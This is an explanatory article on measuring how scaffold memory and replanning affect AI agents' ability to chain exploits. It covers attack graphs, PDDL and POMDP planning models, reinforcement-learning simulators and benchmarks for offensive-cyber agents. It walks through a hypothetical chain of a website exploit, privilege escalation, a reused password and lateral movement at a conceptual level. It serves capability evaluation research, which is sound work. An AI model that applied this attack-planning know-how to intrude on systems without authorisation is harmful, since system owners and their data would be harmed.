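# Measuring how memory and replanning change AI agents' ability to chain exploits

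## Exploits, chains and the software around a model

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that produces text, combined with software that turns the text into actions such as running a command, reading a file or trying again. Security researchers have these agents try to break into computer systems, usually practice ones, and record how far they get. A complete attack normally takes several steps, each of which makes the next one possible. An agent that can perform each step may still fail to link them, so researchers try to measure the two abilities separately. They also want to know how much of the ability to link steps comes from the model and how much comes from the software around it, especially the parts that keep records and revise plans.

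Most of this work belongs to penetration testing, which *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as an authorised, simulated attack meant to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Research on automating it with agents is young. Of the 81 papers on the subject collected in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), two date from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

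### A chain of three steps

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that somebody could exploit or trigger. NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, and most of them amount to this. An exploit is the input or action that turns a software flaw into something the attacker can do. The flaw exists whether or not anyone exploits it.

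A hypothetical company runs a public website on one machine and keeps its customer records on another, which outsiders cannot reach. An attacker who wants the records exploits a flaw in the website by sending input that makes it run the attacker's commands, though only with the narrow permissions of the website's account. The attacker now has a foothold, meaning some access, however limited, from which to continue.

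The website's account cannot open most of the useful files on that machine. The attacker uses a flaw in the operating system to gain administrator rights, which is called privilege escalation. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation*, an entry in a public reference work on attack and defence, explains that attackers can often enter and explore a network without special rights but need higher ones to reach their objective. As administrator, the attacker reads a file in which an employee saved a password, then uses that password to log in to the machine with the records. Moving from one machine to another inside a network is called lateral movement.

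The last step used no software flaw. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* covers this case, since the techniques it describes include logging in with legitimate credentials. An exploit chain is therefore a sequence of steps, which need not all be exploits, where each step gives the access or information that the next requires.

Access does not depend on the attacker's memory in the way that information does. The administrator rights exist on the company's machine and last as long as the session, but the password is useful only if the attacker still has it when the time comes to try it. The attacker also could not have known beforehand that the file existed, and probably looked through many others. Formal planning models represent this uncertainty as a belief state, the probabilities that a planner assigns to what it cannot see. The chain looks direct when traced back from the records to the website,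 but most of the attacker's path forwards consists of detours.

### The agent loop and the context window

A language model doesn't carry out any of these steps on its own. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the most basic way to turn a model into an agent, which is to run it in a loop. Software sends the model a prompt, and the model's output includes a tool call, a request for some action such as running a command. The software executes the action, adds the result (called the observation) to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model to start the next round. An attack on the invented company might take dozens or hundreds of rounds, most of them uneventful.

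The scaffold is all the software around the model, including the loop, the tools, the memory and the planner. Many authors now prefer the term "harness". Some use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the run and "harness" for what operates during it, but Gertler and colleagues point out that the two overlap in practice. They divide this software into eight components. One is planning and another is context and memory. The rest include the tools, the limits on what the agent may access, and the handling of retries and timeouts. They base the division on evidence from coding agents and present its use elsewhere as a hypothesis.

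The model has no memory of earlier rounds except the text that the scaffold sends it. That text must fit in the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Attack tools fill the window quickly because a single network scan or web page can produce thousands of lines.

*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a worked example of how quickly. Suppose a window of 200,000 tokens, of which standing instructions and tool descriptions occupy 12,000. If each phase of a test adds about 28,000 tokens of tool traffic, the window holds

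(200,000 − 12,000) / 28,000 ≈ 6.7

phases, and after that something has to go. The calculation came out of a real failure. In a long security test that ran as one continuous session, the final report contradicted itself, because the evidence from the start of the scan had left the context by the time the model wrote the report. Nothing in the remaining text showed that anything was missing. This is worse than ordinary forgetting, where a person at least tends to know that there was a password and goes to look for it.

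Context windows have grown, and at the same rate of 28,000 tokens a phase, a million-token window would hold about 35 phases. But models can fail to use text that fits in the window. Peng and colleagues describe the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models overlook material far from either end of a long input. Similarly, He and colleagues report that in long tests, text accumulated until the reasoning of single agents degraded.

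When the context window fills, the scaffold usually either discards earlier rounds or replaces them with a shorter version, often a summary written by the model itself, and continues the run from there. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) distinguishes the first method, truncation, from the second, compaction.

On some tasks, compaction hurts performance less than one might fear. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) kept one scaffold fixed and varied the point at which compaction started from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The tasks were long programming and machine-learning research tasks, and none involved attacks. The starting point made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows. But on a test of reproducing published research, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window,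 scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later. That test used only three papers, with two runs each.

The summaries still lost information. In one benchmark, even the first summary left out an average of about one of the task's three rules against cheating. Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information was stored. The agent's progress was in files it could reopen, while the rules were only in the conversation.

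An attack involves both sorts of information. The administrator rights are like the files, since the agent can check at any time whether it still has them. The password is a harder case because it remains in the file on the company's machine, where the agent can in principle read it again, but only if something in the context indicates that the file is worth reading.

### Memory, notes and replanning

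Memory here means a record that the scaffold keeps outside the context window and makes available again later. Peng and colleagues also count text inside the current prompt as memory, but only a separate store helps once the prompt has overflowed. "Scratchpad" is ambiguous in the same way. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the running text within the prompt, while Peng and colleagues use it for notes in a separate store.

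Scaffolds differ in what they keep in memory. Some save every command and its output, while others save a summary of each phase or a searchable collection of methods that worked on earlier targets. Notes are the part of memory that the agent writes itself, and several of the systems in Peng and colleagues' review require it to write one as soon as it finds a credential or a vulnerability. A note is short and easy to find again, but it contains only what seemed important when the agent wrote it. If the agent sees a machine's name in the first hour but doesn't need it until the fifth, it may never write the name down.

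A complete log avoids that problem, but the agent has to search it. Salle and colleagues also tested this approach, saving the full history to a file before each compaction and putting the file's location in the summary. On the paper-reproduction test, the two models with large context windows did about as well as with summaries alone, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to roughly 0.24. Agents evidently don't always use a stored record well, so an experiment that only switches memory on tests storage and use together.

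Replanning means revising the remaining steps after an observation or a failure. Suppose the agent's attempt on the operating-system flaw fails in the invented company. If the agent corrects a mistake in its command and tries again, the plan stays the same. Peng and colleagues call this execution-level feedback. If it gives up on that flaw and searches the website's own files for a password, the plan changes, which they call planning-level feedback. Success can also call for replanning. Once the agent has the password, it should move the machine with the records to the top of its list.

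An agent with a planner does not necessarily replan. In one design that Bouchari and colleagues tested, a planner explores the target, makes a plan and passes it to the part of the agent that acts. When the plan is wrong, the system tends to stop.

Memory and replanning are hard to separate in practice. To return to an option it set aside forty rounds ago, an agent needs a record that the option existed. Many scaffolds for attack agents keep the plan as a tree of possible routes and mark each branch as finished, pending or failed, so the tree is both a plan and a memory. If a researcher adds such a tree and the score goes up, the result alone doesn't show whether memory or replanning caused the improvement.

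### Two meanings of "uplift"

Scaffold uplift is the change in an agent's score when the scaffold changes and the model and budget stay fixed. It can be large. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general questions for AI assistants. Changing the scaffold alone moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on the harder questions. In programming, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a benchmark's tasks in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer. Neither result involves attacks, so they show only that scaffold effects can be this large on other tasks.

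The words "and budget" in the definition matter because a larger budget may also improve results. Gertler and colleagues mention a comparison in which one model, given the same prompt, produced a broken video game as a single agent and a working one in a fuller scaffold with several agents. The broken game took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the working one took six hours and cost $200. The scaffold may have been better, but $200 worth of single-agent attempts might also have produced a working game.

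Human uplift is the change in what people achieve when they have an AI system to help them. It is usually measured in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 researchers who have experience of such trials, calls the term a misnomer because some of the trials find no improvement. The meaning of "uplift" also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI safety institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, while OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) uses "uplift" alone for the gain from a scaffold. When the word appears without an adjective, readers have to check what changed and whose score was measured.

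Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave about half of 157 people access to AI tools and found little sign that the tools helped them complete whole attack chains. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later ran Claude Code on the same challenges with newer models and very little human involvement, and it solved each in under an hour. Comparing the two results doesn't measure either kind of uplift, because the model, the scaffold and the role of the human all changed between the studies.

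### Two questions

How can a test tell skill at single exploits from skill at chaining? A success at the whole chain demonstrates both. A failure is ambiguous, as the agent may have been unable to use the operating-system flaw, or may have used it and then done nothing with the password. Some arithmetic helps. Suppose that an agent, placed directly before each of the three steps in turn, completes each of them 80% of the time. If the steps were independent and equally hard in sequence, it would complete the chain in

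0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

of its attempts. An agent that in fact manages 20% is losing a good deal somewhere between the steps. The comparison is rough, since whoever places an agent in front of a flaw has already done the work of finding the right place to look. Even so, He and colleagues conclude from the benchmarks they reviewed that competence at individual steps does not necessarily add up to success on a full chain. They also found that most benchmarks record only whether the agent finished, which hides where it stopped; partial credit for intermediate results is one remedy.

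The other question is how much the scaffold adds to each of the two skills. If agents fail because they lose earlier findings, extra memory should help more with long chains than with short, single exploits. A single exploit often fits entirely in the context window, while a long chain depends on facts, such as passwords, found much earlier in the run. An experiment can test this by comparing how much extra memory raises scores on each. If the gains were equal, the recovery of forgotten findings would be a poor explanation for them.

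## Formal models of attack planning

Attack-planning programs predate language models that can carry out attacks. Researchers have been building formal models of how an attacker gets through a network since the late 1990s, and these models differ mainly in how much the attacker knows at the start. If the attacker has complete knowledge, a computer can quickly find a chain of exploits by searching. Otherwise, the attacker has to collect information during the attack and remember it, and researchers can use mathematics to state exactly what its memory must preserve.

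### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows which attack steps make others possible in a given network. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, traces the idea to 1998 and warns that the term is "heavily overloaded". In some early versions, each point in the graph stood for everything the attacker controlled at one moment, and each line stood for a single attack step. In later versions, a point often stands for one fact, such as the attacker having administrator rights on the web server.

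The size of the map depends on whether its entries are situations or facts. If all that matters about a machine is whether the attacker controls it, a map of facts needs one entry per machine. A map of situations needs 2²⁰ entries, about a million, for a network of 20 machines, and about a trillion for a network of 40. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013) cites a 2005 review which found that most methods for building attack graphs had handled only networks of fewer than 20 machines.

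The smaller map works only if the attacker never loses anything already gained, an assumption called monotonicity. Hoffmann finds it reasonable because attackers usually keep access rights and passwords unless the defenders notice the attack and end it. A language-model agent can break the assumption by losing a password from its context. This could not happen to the older planners, which were ordinary programs that kept every fact they recorded.

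### Planning with complete knowledge

Classical planning searches for one route and leaves most of the map undrawn. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026) gives the standard definition of a planning problem as a tuple

⟨S, A, γ, s₀, S_G⟩

where S is the set of possible states, A the set of available actions, s₀ the initial state and S_G the set of goal states. The function γ gives the state that follows when the attacker takes a particular action in a particular state. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a goal state. Since γ always returns exactly one next state, chance has no place in the model.

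Nobody writes out γ state by state. Most of this work uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. As *CVE2AP* (2026) explains, a PDDL description gives each action preconditions, which must hold before the attacker can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The modeller adds the starting facts and the goal, and a general-purpose planner does the search. The attack on the invented company would look roughly like this:

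| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the website | Website reachable; flaw present | Limited access to the web server |
| Escalate privileges | Limited access; flaw in the operating system | Administrator rights |
| Read the saved password | Administrator rights; file present | Password |
| Log in to the records machine | Password; connection from the web server | Access to the records |

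Each effect supplies a precondition of the next action. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) expresses the same idea in terms of the capabilities an attack requires and those it gains. But the table also contains preconditions that no action supplies, such as the presence of a flaw. Whether these hold depends on the target, and a classical planner has to receive that information as input.

In work first presented in 2010, Lucangeli Obes and colleagues connected a planner of this kind to a commercial penetration-testing tool, which then executed the plans. Each exploit needed a separate action for every operating system it worked on, so the tool's exploits became as many as 1,800 actions. In a simulated network of 480 machines, the planner found an attack in 25 seconds. Plans that moved through 20 machines in succession had more than 60 steps, but they used no more memory than short plans,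 and running time rose slowly with chain length.

Hoffmann explains that this is so easy because every exploit in the model turns control of one machine into control of another and changes nothing else. With a single target machine, the planner solves the same problem as a navigation system finding the shortest route. A long chain therefore isn't hard to find for a program that has all the facts and searches systematically, but a language-model agent may lack the facts or the systematic search.

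In the 2010 system, the facts came from scans that the tool ran before planning. The scans left gaps, and the planner treated the most plausible configuration of each machine as certain. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues name incomplete knowledge as an important question for future work. They also note that a plan reaches its goal only if every action in it succeeds, and that even well-tested exploits sometimes fail.

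Other planners were used less on real networks. *HARMer* (2020), which describes a system for automating attacks, reviewed the planning literature and found that researchers had used only a few of the proposed methods to drive an automated attacker. Researchers are still interested in classical planning. CVE2AP uses language models to write the PDDL descriptions, and CheckMate pairs a classical planner with a language model.

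### The links in 386 public exploit chains

Published exploits can be used to check how well preconditions and effects describe the chains that people build. In *CHAINAGENT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7,251 published exploits from three public repositories and kept the 386 web attacks in which an earlier step makes a later one possible. A language model broke each exploit into steps, and the researchers checked and corrected the result by hand.

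This selection rule excluded any attack without a structure of preconditions and effects, so the study can't show that multi-step attacks in general have that structure. The study does show how long the chains are and what each step provides for the next.

The 386 chains are short, averaging 2.2 components each. In total, they contain 857 components joined by 478 connections. A straight chain has one fewer connection than it has components, so if every chain were straight, there would be 857 − 386 = 471 connections. The actual number is only seven higher, so almost all of the chains must be straight, most of them with two components.

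Of the components, 808 are vulnerabilities. The other 49 are intended functions of the program that the attacker repurposes, such as a scheduler that runs any task it finds in a database, including one the attacker has inserted. Such functions occur in 49 chains (12.7%). Most chains (366, or 94.8%) end with the attacker running unauthorised code or commands.

Of the 422 connections from one vulnerability to another, 45.0% run through a credential such as a password, an access key or a session token. Files are the next most common link, at 19.7%. In contrast, 59.2% of the 49 connections from a vulnerability to an intended function run through the application's configuration. Wang and colleagues found no fixed pairings between types of vulnerability, because the same type can leak a password in one chain and write a file in another. This supports the planners' practice of describing an action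 by what it needs and what it provides, rather than by the kind of flaw.

A credential, unlike a changed configuration, helps only an attacker who still has it, so close to half of the links between vulnerabilities could break if an agent forgot what it had found. These chains probably wouldn't break often, though, because with two components there is little time to forget anything. Published exploits also leave out the detours taken to find them, and the study covers only web applications, with none of the long movement through a network that fills a context window.

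### Actions that may fail

The simplest way to include uncertainty in a plan is to give each action a probability of success. *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) uses figures from a test laboratory that ran all of a company's exploits every night on more than 748 virtual machines. For a sequence of independent steps, the planner multiplies the probabilities, as in the calculation that gave 0.51 for the invented company's three steps.

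When several actions could achieve the same result, their order affects the average time taken but not the chance that at least one works. Suppose one option takes ten minutes and works half the time, while another takes two minutes and works a quarter of the time. In either order, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.63. Trying the slow one first takes 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 minutes on average, and trying the quick one first takes 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.5 minutes. A planner built on such calculations handled networks of up to 1,000 machines and was fast enough to replan after every action.

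The speed depends on the assumption of independence, and Hoffmann shows where that goes wrong. An exploit that succeeds on 30% of machines typically works every time on some machines and never on the others, because the outcome depends on how each machine is set up. If a planner reads the 0.3 as a chance per attempt, ten attempts on the same machine appear to succeed with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

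although the real figure is still 0.3. Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each exploit only once on each machine. The planner then has to keep track of what it has already tried, so even this simple model requires a memory of failures.

Language-model agents complicate the rule somewhat. An agent may fail because it made a mistake in its command, in which case a second attempt makes sense. The record therefore has to include why an attempt failed, as far as the agent can tell.

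### Hidden states and beliefs

A fixed probability of success has another defect, which is that nothing the attacker learns can change it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) removes this defect by treating the target's configuration as a fact that exists but that the attacker can't see directly. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, define it by a tuple that, with Ω for the set of observations, reads

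⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, r, b₀⟩

S and A are the states and actions, as before. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the attacker then observes o. The reward r is positive for gaining control of a machine, while time and the risk of detection reduce it. The initial belief b₀ assigns a probability to every state before the attack begins.

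From then on the planner works with a belief state b. After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then shifts weight towards the states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with an extra step for actions that change the state.

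Take a single machine that either has a certain flaw or does not. The prior probability that it has the flaw is 0.3, and a scan gives the right answer 90% of the time in both cases. Scanning changes nothing on the machine, so only the observation matters. After a positive result the belief becomes

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

and after a negative result it falls to 0.03 / 0.66 ≈ 0.05. If the result then disappears from the agent's context and no note replaces it, the agent is back at 0.3. It has paid for the scan and acts as though the scan had never happened.

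How much this costs depends on what the agent would have done with the result. Suppose that control of the machine is worth 100 points, and that an attempt costs 50 points and succeeds whenever the flaw is there. At a belief of 0.79 the attempt gains about 29 points on average, while at 0.3 it loses 20. An agent that keeps the scan result makes the attempt only after a positive, which occurs 34% of the time, so it gains

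0.34 × 29.4 ≈ 10

points per machine, minus the cost of the scan. An agent that loses the result never makes the attempt and gains nothing.

If each attempt deducts only 10 points, the forgetful agent does well to attack every machine and gains 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 points on average. The agent with a memory skips the machines that scanned negative and gains 23.6. Remembering the scan result is therefore worth 3.6 points, compared with ten when the penalty per attempt was larger. An experiment might find that memory adds little simply because the penalty for failed attempts is very small.

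Unlike this noisy scan, a test in the paper by Sarraute and colleagues always returns the same result for the same configuration. It is imprecise only because several configurations may share a result. In one example, the planner starts with eight configurations, each with probability ⅛. A test of the operating system rules out four of them and raises the rest to ¼. If the planner instead tries an exploit and fails, it can rule out the one configuration in which the exploit would have worked, and the other seven rise to ⅐. The planner learns nothing from repeating a test in that model. With the noisy scan, a second positive result would raise the belief from 0.79 to 0.97 if the errors in the two scans were independent.

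### What a memory has to preserve

The belief state is useful here because it is sufficient, meaning that if two histories lead to the same belief, the best next action is the same after both. The agent can therefore discard the histories. *NASimJax* (2026), which presents a simulator for training attack agents, treats a belief state as equivalent to the whole history of observations and says an agent must act on one or the other. For a language-model agent, the history corresponds to a complete log and the belief state to a good set of notes. One line recording that a scan was positive, and how reliable such scans are, can replace a thousand lines of output.

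An agent's notes need to record failures as well as successes. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) describes a case with two exploits that the same protective mechanism blocks. After a port scan, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of success. With a reward of 100 and a cost of 10, it is worth trying because the average gain is 10. But if the attacker tries the first exploit and fails, the mechanism is probably switched on. The second exploit's chance of success then drops to about 5%, which makes the average result a loss of 5, and the best policy is to give up on this route. An agent that records only successes would still use the 20% estimate and try the second exploit.

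What belongs in a language-model agent's notes is harder to specify, because a belief state is sufficient only relative to a predefined list of possible states. The agent has no such list, so it has to guess what will matter later.

Sarraute and colleagues leave passwords out of the POMDP and suggest representing a password as an additional connection between two machines. Once the attacker controls the first machine, the connection to the second stays open. This works for a planner that stores information reliably, but it can't represent an agent forgetting a credential, and credentials are the most frequent link in the public web chains.

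### Policies and revised plans

The solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each belief the planner might hold. A classical plan is a single sequence of actions, and the planner has to make a new one if something unexpected happens. Both approaches respond to observations, but the machine with the prior of 0.3 shows why even frequent replanning is not as good as a policy.

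A classical planner needs definite facts, so it treats the most probable state as true. When the probability of the flaw is 0.3, it assumes the flaw is absent and leaves this machine out of its plan. No step fails because of that omission, so nothing prompts a revision or shows whether the assumption was wrong. The planner also leaves out a scan of the machine, which would take time and change nothing in a classical plan. A policy includes the scan if scanning loses the attacker fewer than the ten points that the result is worth, because one of the two possible results would change what the attacker does next.

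In the earlier of the two POMDP papers, Sarraute and colleagues compare the two approaches on a target where the attacker has four exploits. Existing tools would scan for everything first, then launch whichever exploits matched. The computed policy starts with one test relevant to the two most promising exploits. If the result is favourable, it immediately launches the one more likely to work, without identifying the operating system, because that information would not be worth the effort. It runs further tests only when exploits fail.

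Scanning everything first is still a workable substitute for a policy, but it takes time and generates network traffic. The amount of each was still unknown when Sarraute and colleagues wrote *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*. They had not yet compared their approach with the scan-then-plan method already in commercial use, and they called that comparison an important open question.

Language-model agents don't compute policies in this sense, but the distinction applies to their scaffolds. If a scaffold prompts the agent to replan only after a failure, the agent can recover from failed steps but will not return to options it ruled out by mistake. A scaffold that has the agent review its plan after every observation and consider what is worth finding out comes closer to a policy. Two experiments on "replanning" may therefore test quite different things.

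### Large state spaces and unknown probabilities

POMDPs describe the attacker's situation well, but solving them exactly is feasible only for very small networks. Each state specifies the configuration of every machine, so M machines with C configurations each have about Cᴹ states. The case with two exploits and one protective mechanism needs 20 states for a single machine, and ten such machines would need about ten trillion.

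In *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, the solver could handle at most seven machines, even in the simplest setting, which has three states per machine. Eight machines give 3⁸ + 1 = 6,562 states (the extra one represents the end of the attack), and the solver ran out of memory while reading in the problem. The computer had only 3 GB of memory, but more wouldn't help much because each added machine roughly triples the number of states.

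*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* avoids the problem by solving a separate POMDP for each machine and combining the solutions according to the network's layout. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, this took less than 37 seconds. On networks of up to six machines, which were small enough to solve exactly, the approximation lost 1.96% of the attack's value on average and 14.1% at worst. The average loss grew with network size, reaching 4.37% at six machines. The loss at 100 machines is unknown because there is no exact solution to compare with.

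The probabilities themselves are a more basic difficulty. Sarraute and colleagues derived the initial belief from a simple model of software updates, in which each program independently either stays as it is or moves to a newer version each day, and they estimated the daily rates by hand. Hoffmann, who had worked on both papers, wrote in 2015 that the question of how to obtain an initial belief was "still wide open". The answer matters a great deal. If only 10% of machines have the flaw, a positive result from the 90% scan justifies a belief of

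(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

and an attempt that costs 50 points no longer gains anything on average. An agent could remember the scan perfectly and still make a poor decision because it started from the wrong prior. More memory would not correct that.

The models also leave out defenders. If the network's administrator notices the attack and responds, the problem becomes a game against an opponent, and the network's configuration is no longer fixed. Sarraute and colleagues acknowledge this at the end of their paper and say that the question mark in its title is deliberate.

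### Learning in simulated networks

Reinforcement learning can find a policy without being given the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The agent, here a small program and not a language model, takes actions in a simulated network, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn more reward. Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, supported this approach, arguing that software and exploits change too fast to keep a model of their outcomes up to date. In a purpose-built simulator, Schwartz's agents found optimal attack routes through a range of networks, starting with only the layout and the available actions. The methods were practical only for small networks.

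The unknown probabilities don't go away, however. Somebody has to put them into the simulator, and the agent learns whatever policy suits those numbers.

Much of the work that followed also let the agent see the complete state of the network, which removes the need for memory. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) instead shows the agent only the result of its latest action, so information about one machine is no longer in its input once it acts on another. The agent has to gain administrator rights on two sensitive machines in a network of five to eight, and the simulator generates a new network for every run.

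The researchers used the same learning method with four kinds of memory and with no memory. In one version, the agent received its most recent observations together with the current one. In another, it received a running record of everything it had found so far. The other two versions with memory used an LSTM and a Transformer-XL, neural networks that learn what to retain.

The agent with the running record collected the highest reward and settled on a policy after about one million training steps, compared with two million for the Transformer-XL and four million for the other versions. The agent without memory still reached its goal but took far more steps. Simon and colleagues tuned each version with 250 trials, so poor tuning of the others is less likely to explain the running record's advantage.

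The record that performed best is cruder than a belief state, but it was evidently enough for this task. It contains only positive findings, so a scan that finds nothing looks the same as no scan. It also omits whether earlier actions succeeded. In the noisy scan example, it would preserve the belief of 0.79 and discard the belief of 0.05.

The agents with the running record, the recent observations and the Transformer-XL all finished in 15 to 20 steps on average, but the Transformer-XL agent had learned to skip scanning and try one exploit after another until something worked. Scanning had little benefit because the simulator had only two operating systems, two services and two processes, so there were few exploits to try. The penalties for guessing were also small. The agent lost 3 points for each exploit attempt and 1 for each scan, and gained 100 for each sensitive machine. Trying everything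 would be a much worse strategy with hundreds of exploits, or with an alarm that goes off after the third failure.

Simon and colleagues also trained the agent with the running record on four fixed networks, to test the effect of constantly changing the networks during training. It scored 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. When trained on constantly changing networks, it scored 167 on both familiar and new networks. An agent in a fixed network can memorise which action comes next and ignore its findings, so a high score there is no evidence that it uses what it has found. The same concern applies to any memory test that reuses its targets.

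The Transformer-XL's poor result here does not show that language models make poor use of a long context. That network learned the task from scratch, whereas a language model is already trained and can read a note in plain words. The networks were also small. Simon and colleagues expect a running record to become brittle when machines shut down or firewall rules change during the attack, since old entries would then be wrong.

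The simulator simplifies the attack itself most of all. The agent picks exploits from a menu, and each works 90% of the time if the target has the right software and the agent has the necessary access. The agent never has to write a command, read an error message or adapt a tool, so its score depends almost entirely on which steps it chooses and in what order, rather than on its skill at carrying them out.

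## From planning models to tests of single steps and whole chains

The formal models treat what an attacker knows, does and remembers as separate things, and the designer of a test can vary each of them for a language-model agent. For the attack on the invented company, the choices would look like this:

| Element of the model | Choice in the test | In the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | What the agent learns before it starts | Whether it knows which flaw the website has |
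| Single action | A test that begins just before one step | It starts with limited access and has to gain administrator rights |
| Dependency | A score for each link between steps | Whether it uses the saved password on the records machine |
| Observation | How long a finding has to last | The number of actions between reading the password and using it |
| Irreversible change | A limit on retries | The account locks after a few wrong passwords |

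### Starting information and single steps

An agent that never finds the flaw in a web application can't show whether it could exploit it. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) first have agents try to identify the vulnerability. If an agent gets it wrong, the researchers give it the correct identifier and then test whether it can exploit the flaw. In POMDP terms, they replace an uncertain belief with a correct one and leave the action unchanged.

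They report that exploitation reached 90%, while unaided identification stayed at around 50%. But agents had a library of verified exploit templates in the runs that produced the 90% figure, and not in those that produced the 50% figure. Without the library, on the same 50 vulnerabilities, Hexstrike-AI, the strongest of the five agents at exploitation, identified 54% and exploited 66%. For each of the other four agents, the two rates differed by no more than two percentage points. With the library, identification rose to between 84% and 90%, and exploitation ranged from 62% to 90%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that finding flaws is much harder for agents than exploiting them.

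It is better evidence of how much a single final score can hide. If identification and exploitation were independent, Hexstrike-AI would manage both in

0.54 × 0.66 ≈ 0.36

of cases. An end-to-end test would then report 36% for an agent that can exploit 66% of the flaws once it knows what they are.

Other benchmarks use different tasks for single steps and for chains. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) includes challenges confined to one service or machine, which measure exploitation alone, and simulated networks in which the agent has to combine several skills. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has separate tracks for web applications and for networks of several machines, and *ExploitBench* (2026) divides even a single exploit into 16 separately measured capabilities. A lower score on the network tasks may reflect harder flaws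 rather than weak chaining, so a fair comparison has to use single steps taken from the same chain.

### Findings that have to last

A designer can test memory by varying how much work an agent must do between finding information and using it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a task in which the agent has to read a piece of information generated for that run, complete 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, and then use the information. Everything else stays the same. The long version of an earlier task by the same researchers also required the agent to discover something extra, so a lower score could have meant either that the agent forgot the information or that it never found it.

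Even in the cleaner task, a failed run is evidence of forgetting only if the agent had seen the information. Shao and colleagues call seeing it "exposure". They report how many runs reach exposure and how many of those succeed, alongside the overall success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually finished the task after exposure, but many of its runs failed before that point, so its overall success rate made it seem bad at reusing information.

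The researchers suspected that the model was confusing the different services on the target. In each of 92 matched sets of runs, one run received a hint about telling the services apart, another received an uninformative message of the same length, and a third received nothing. The model saw the information in 95.4% of the runs with the hint and 65.5% of those with the uninformative message. A better memory would have done little for this agent, since in most of its failures it had not yet seen the information.

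When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint made the model less likely to see the information. Seeing it also no longer reliably predicted success, which means many failures came later in the task, where memory could matter. A diagnosis of where agents fail may hold for only one generation of models.

Success after exposure is also a limited measure, because the runs that reach exposure are a selected group. If one agent reaches exposure in every run and another only on the easier targets, the second may appear to have the better memory.

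### Multiplying the steps

The probability of finishing a chain is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it:

P(finish) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

Here Sᵢ means that step i succeeds, and the vertical bar means "given". The rule holds whenever the agent has to complete all the steps in this order, even if the steps aren't independent.

If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time given the steps before it, the agent finishes the chain in 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of its runs. At 95% per step, it finishes in 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. An increase of five percentage points per step thus raises the completion rate by 25 points, so a modest improvement in a model can look like a sudden new ability. Small measurement errors are amplified in the same way. In a test with 20 runs per step, 18 successes give 90% and 19 give 95%, so one more success at each step raises the predicted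 completion rate from 0.35 to 0.60.

The product also shows where an improvement would help most. If nine steps each succeed with probability 0.95 and one with probability 0.20, the agent finishes about 13% of the time. Raising the weak step to 0.95 would increase this to 60%, while making the other nine perfect would increase it only to 20%. Rodriguez and colleagues used records of past intrusions and interviews with experts to find a related kind of weak point, the phases of an attack that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They then chose challenges that test those phases.

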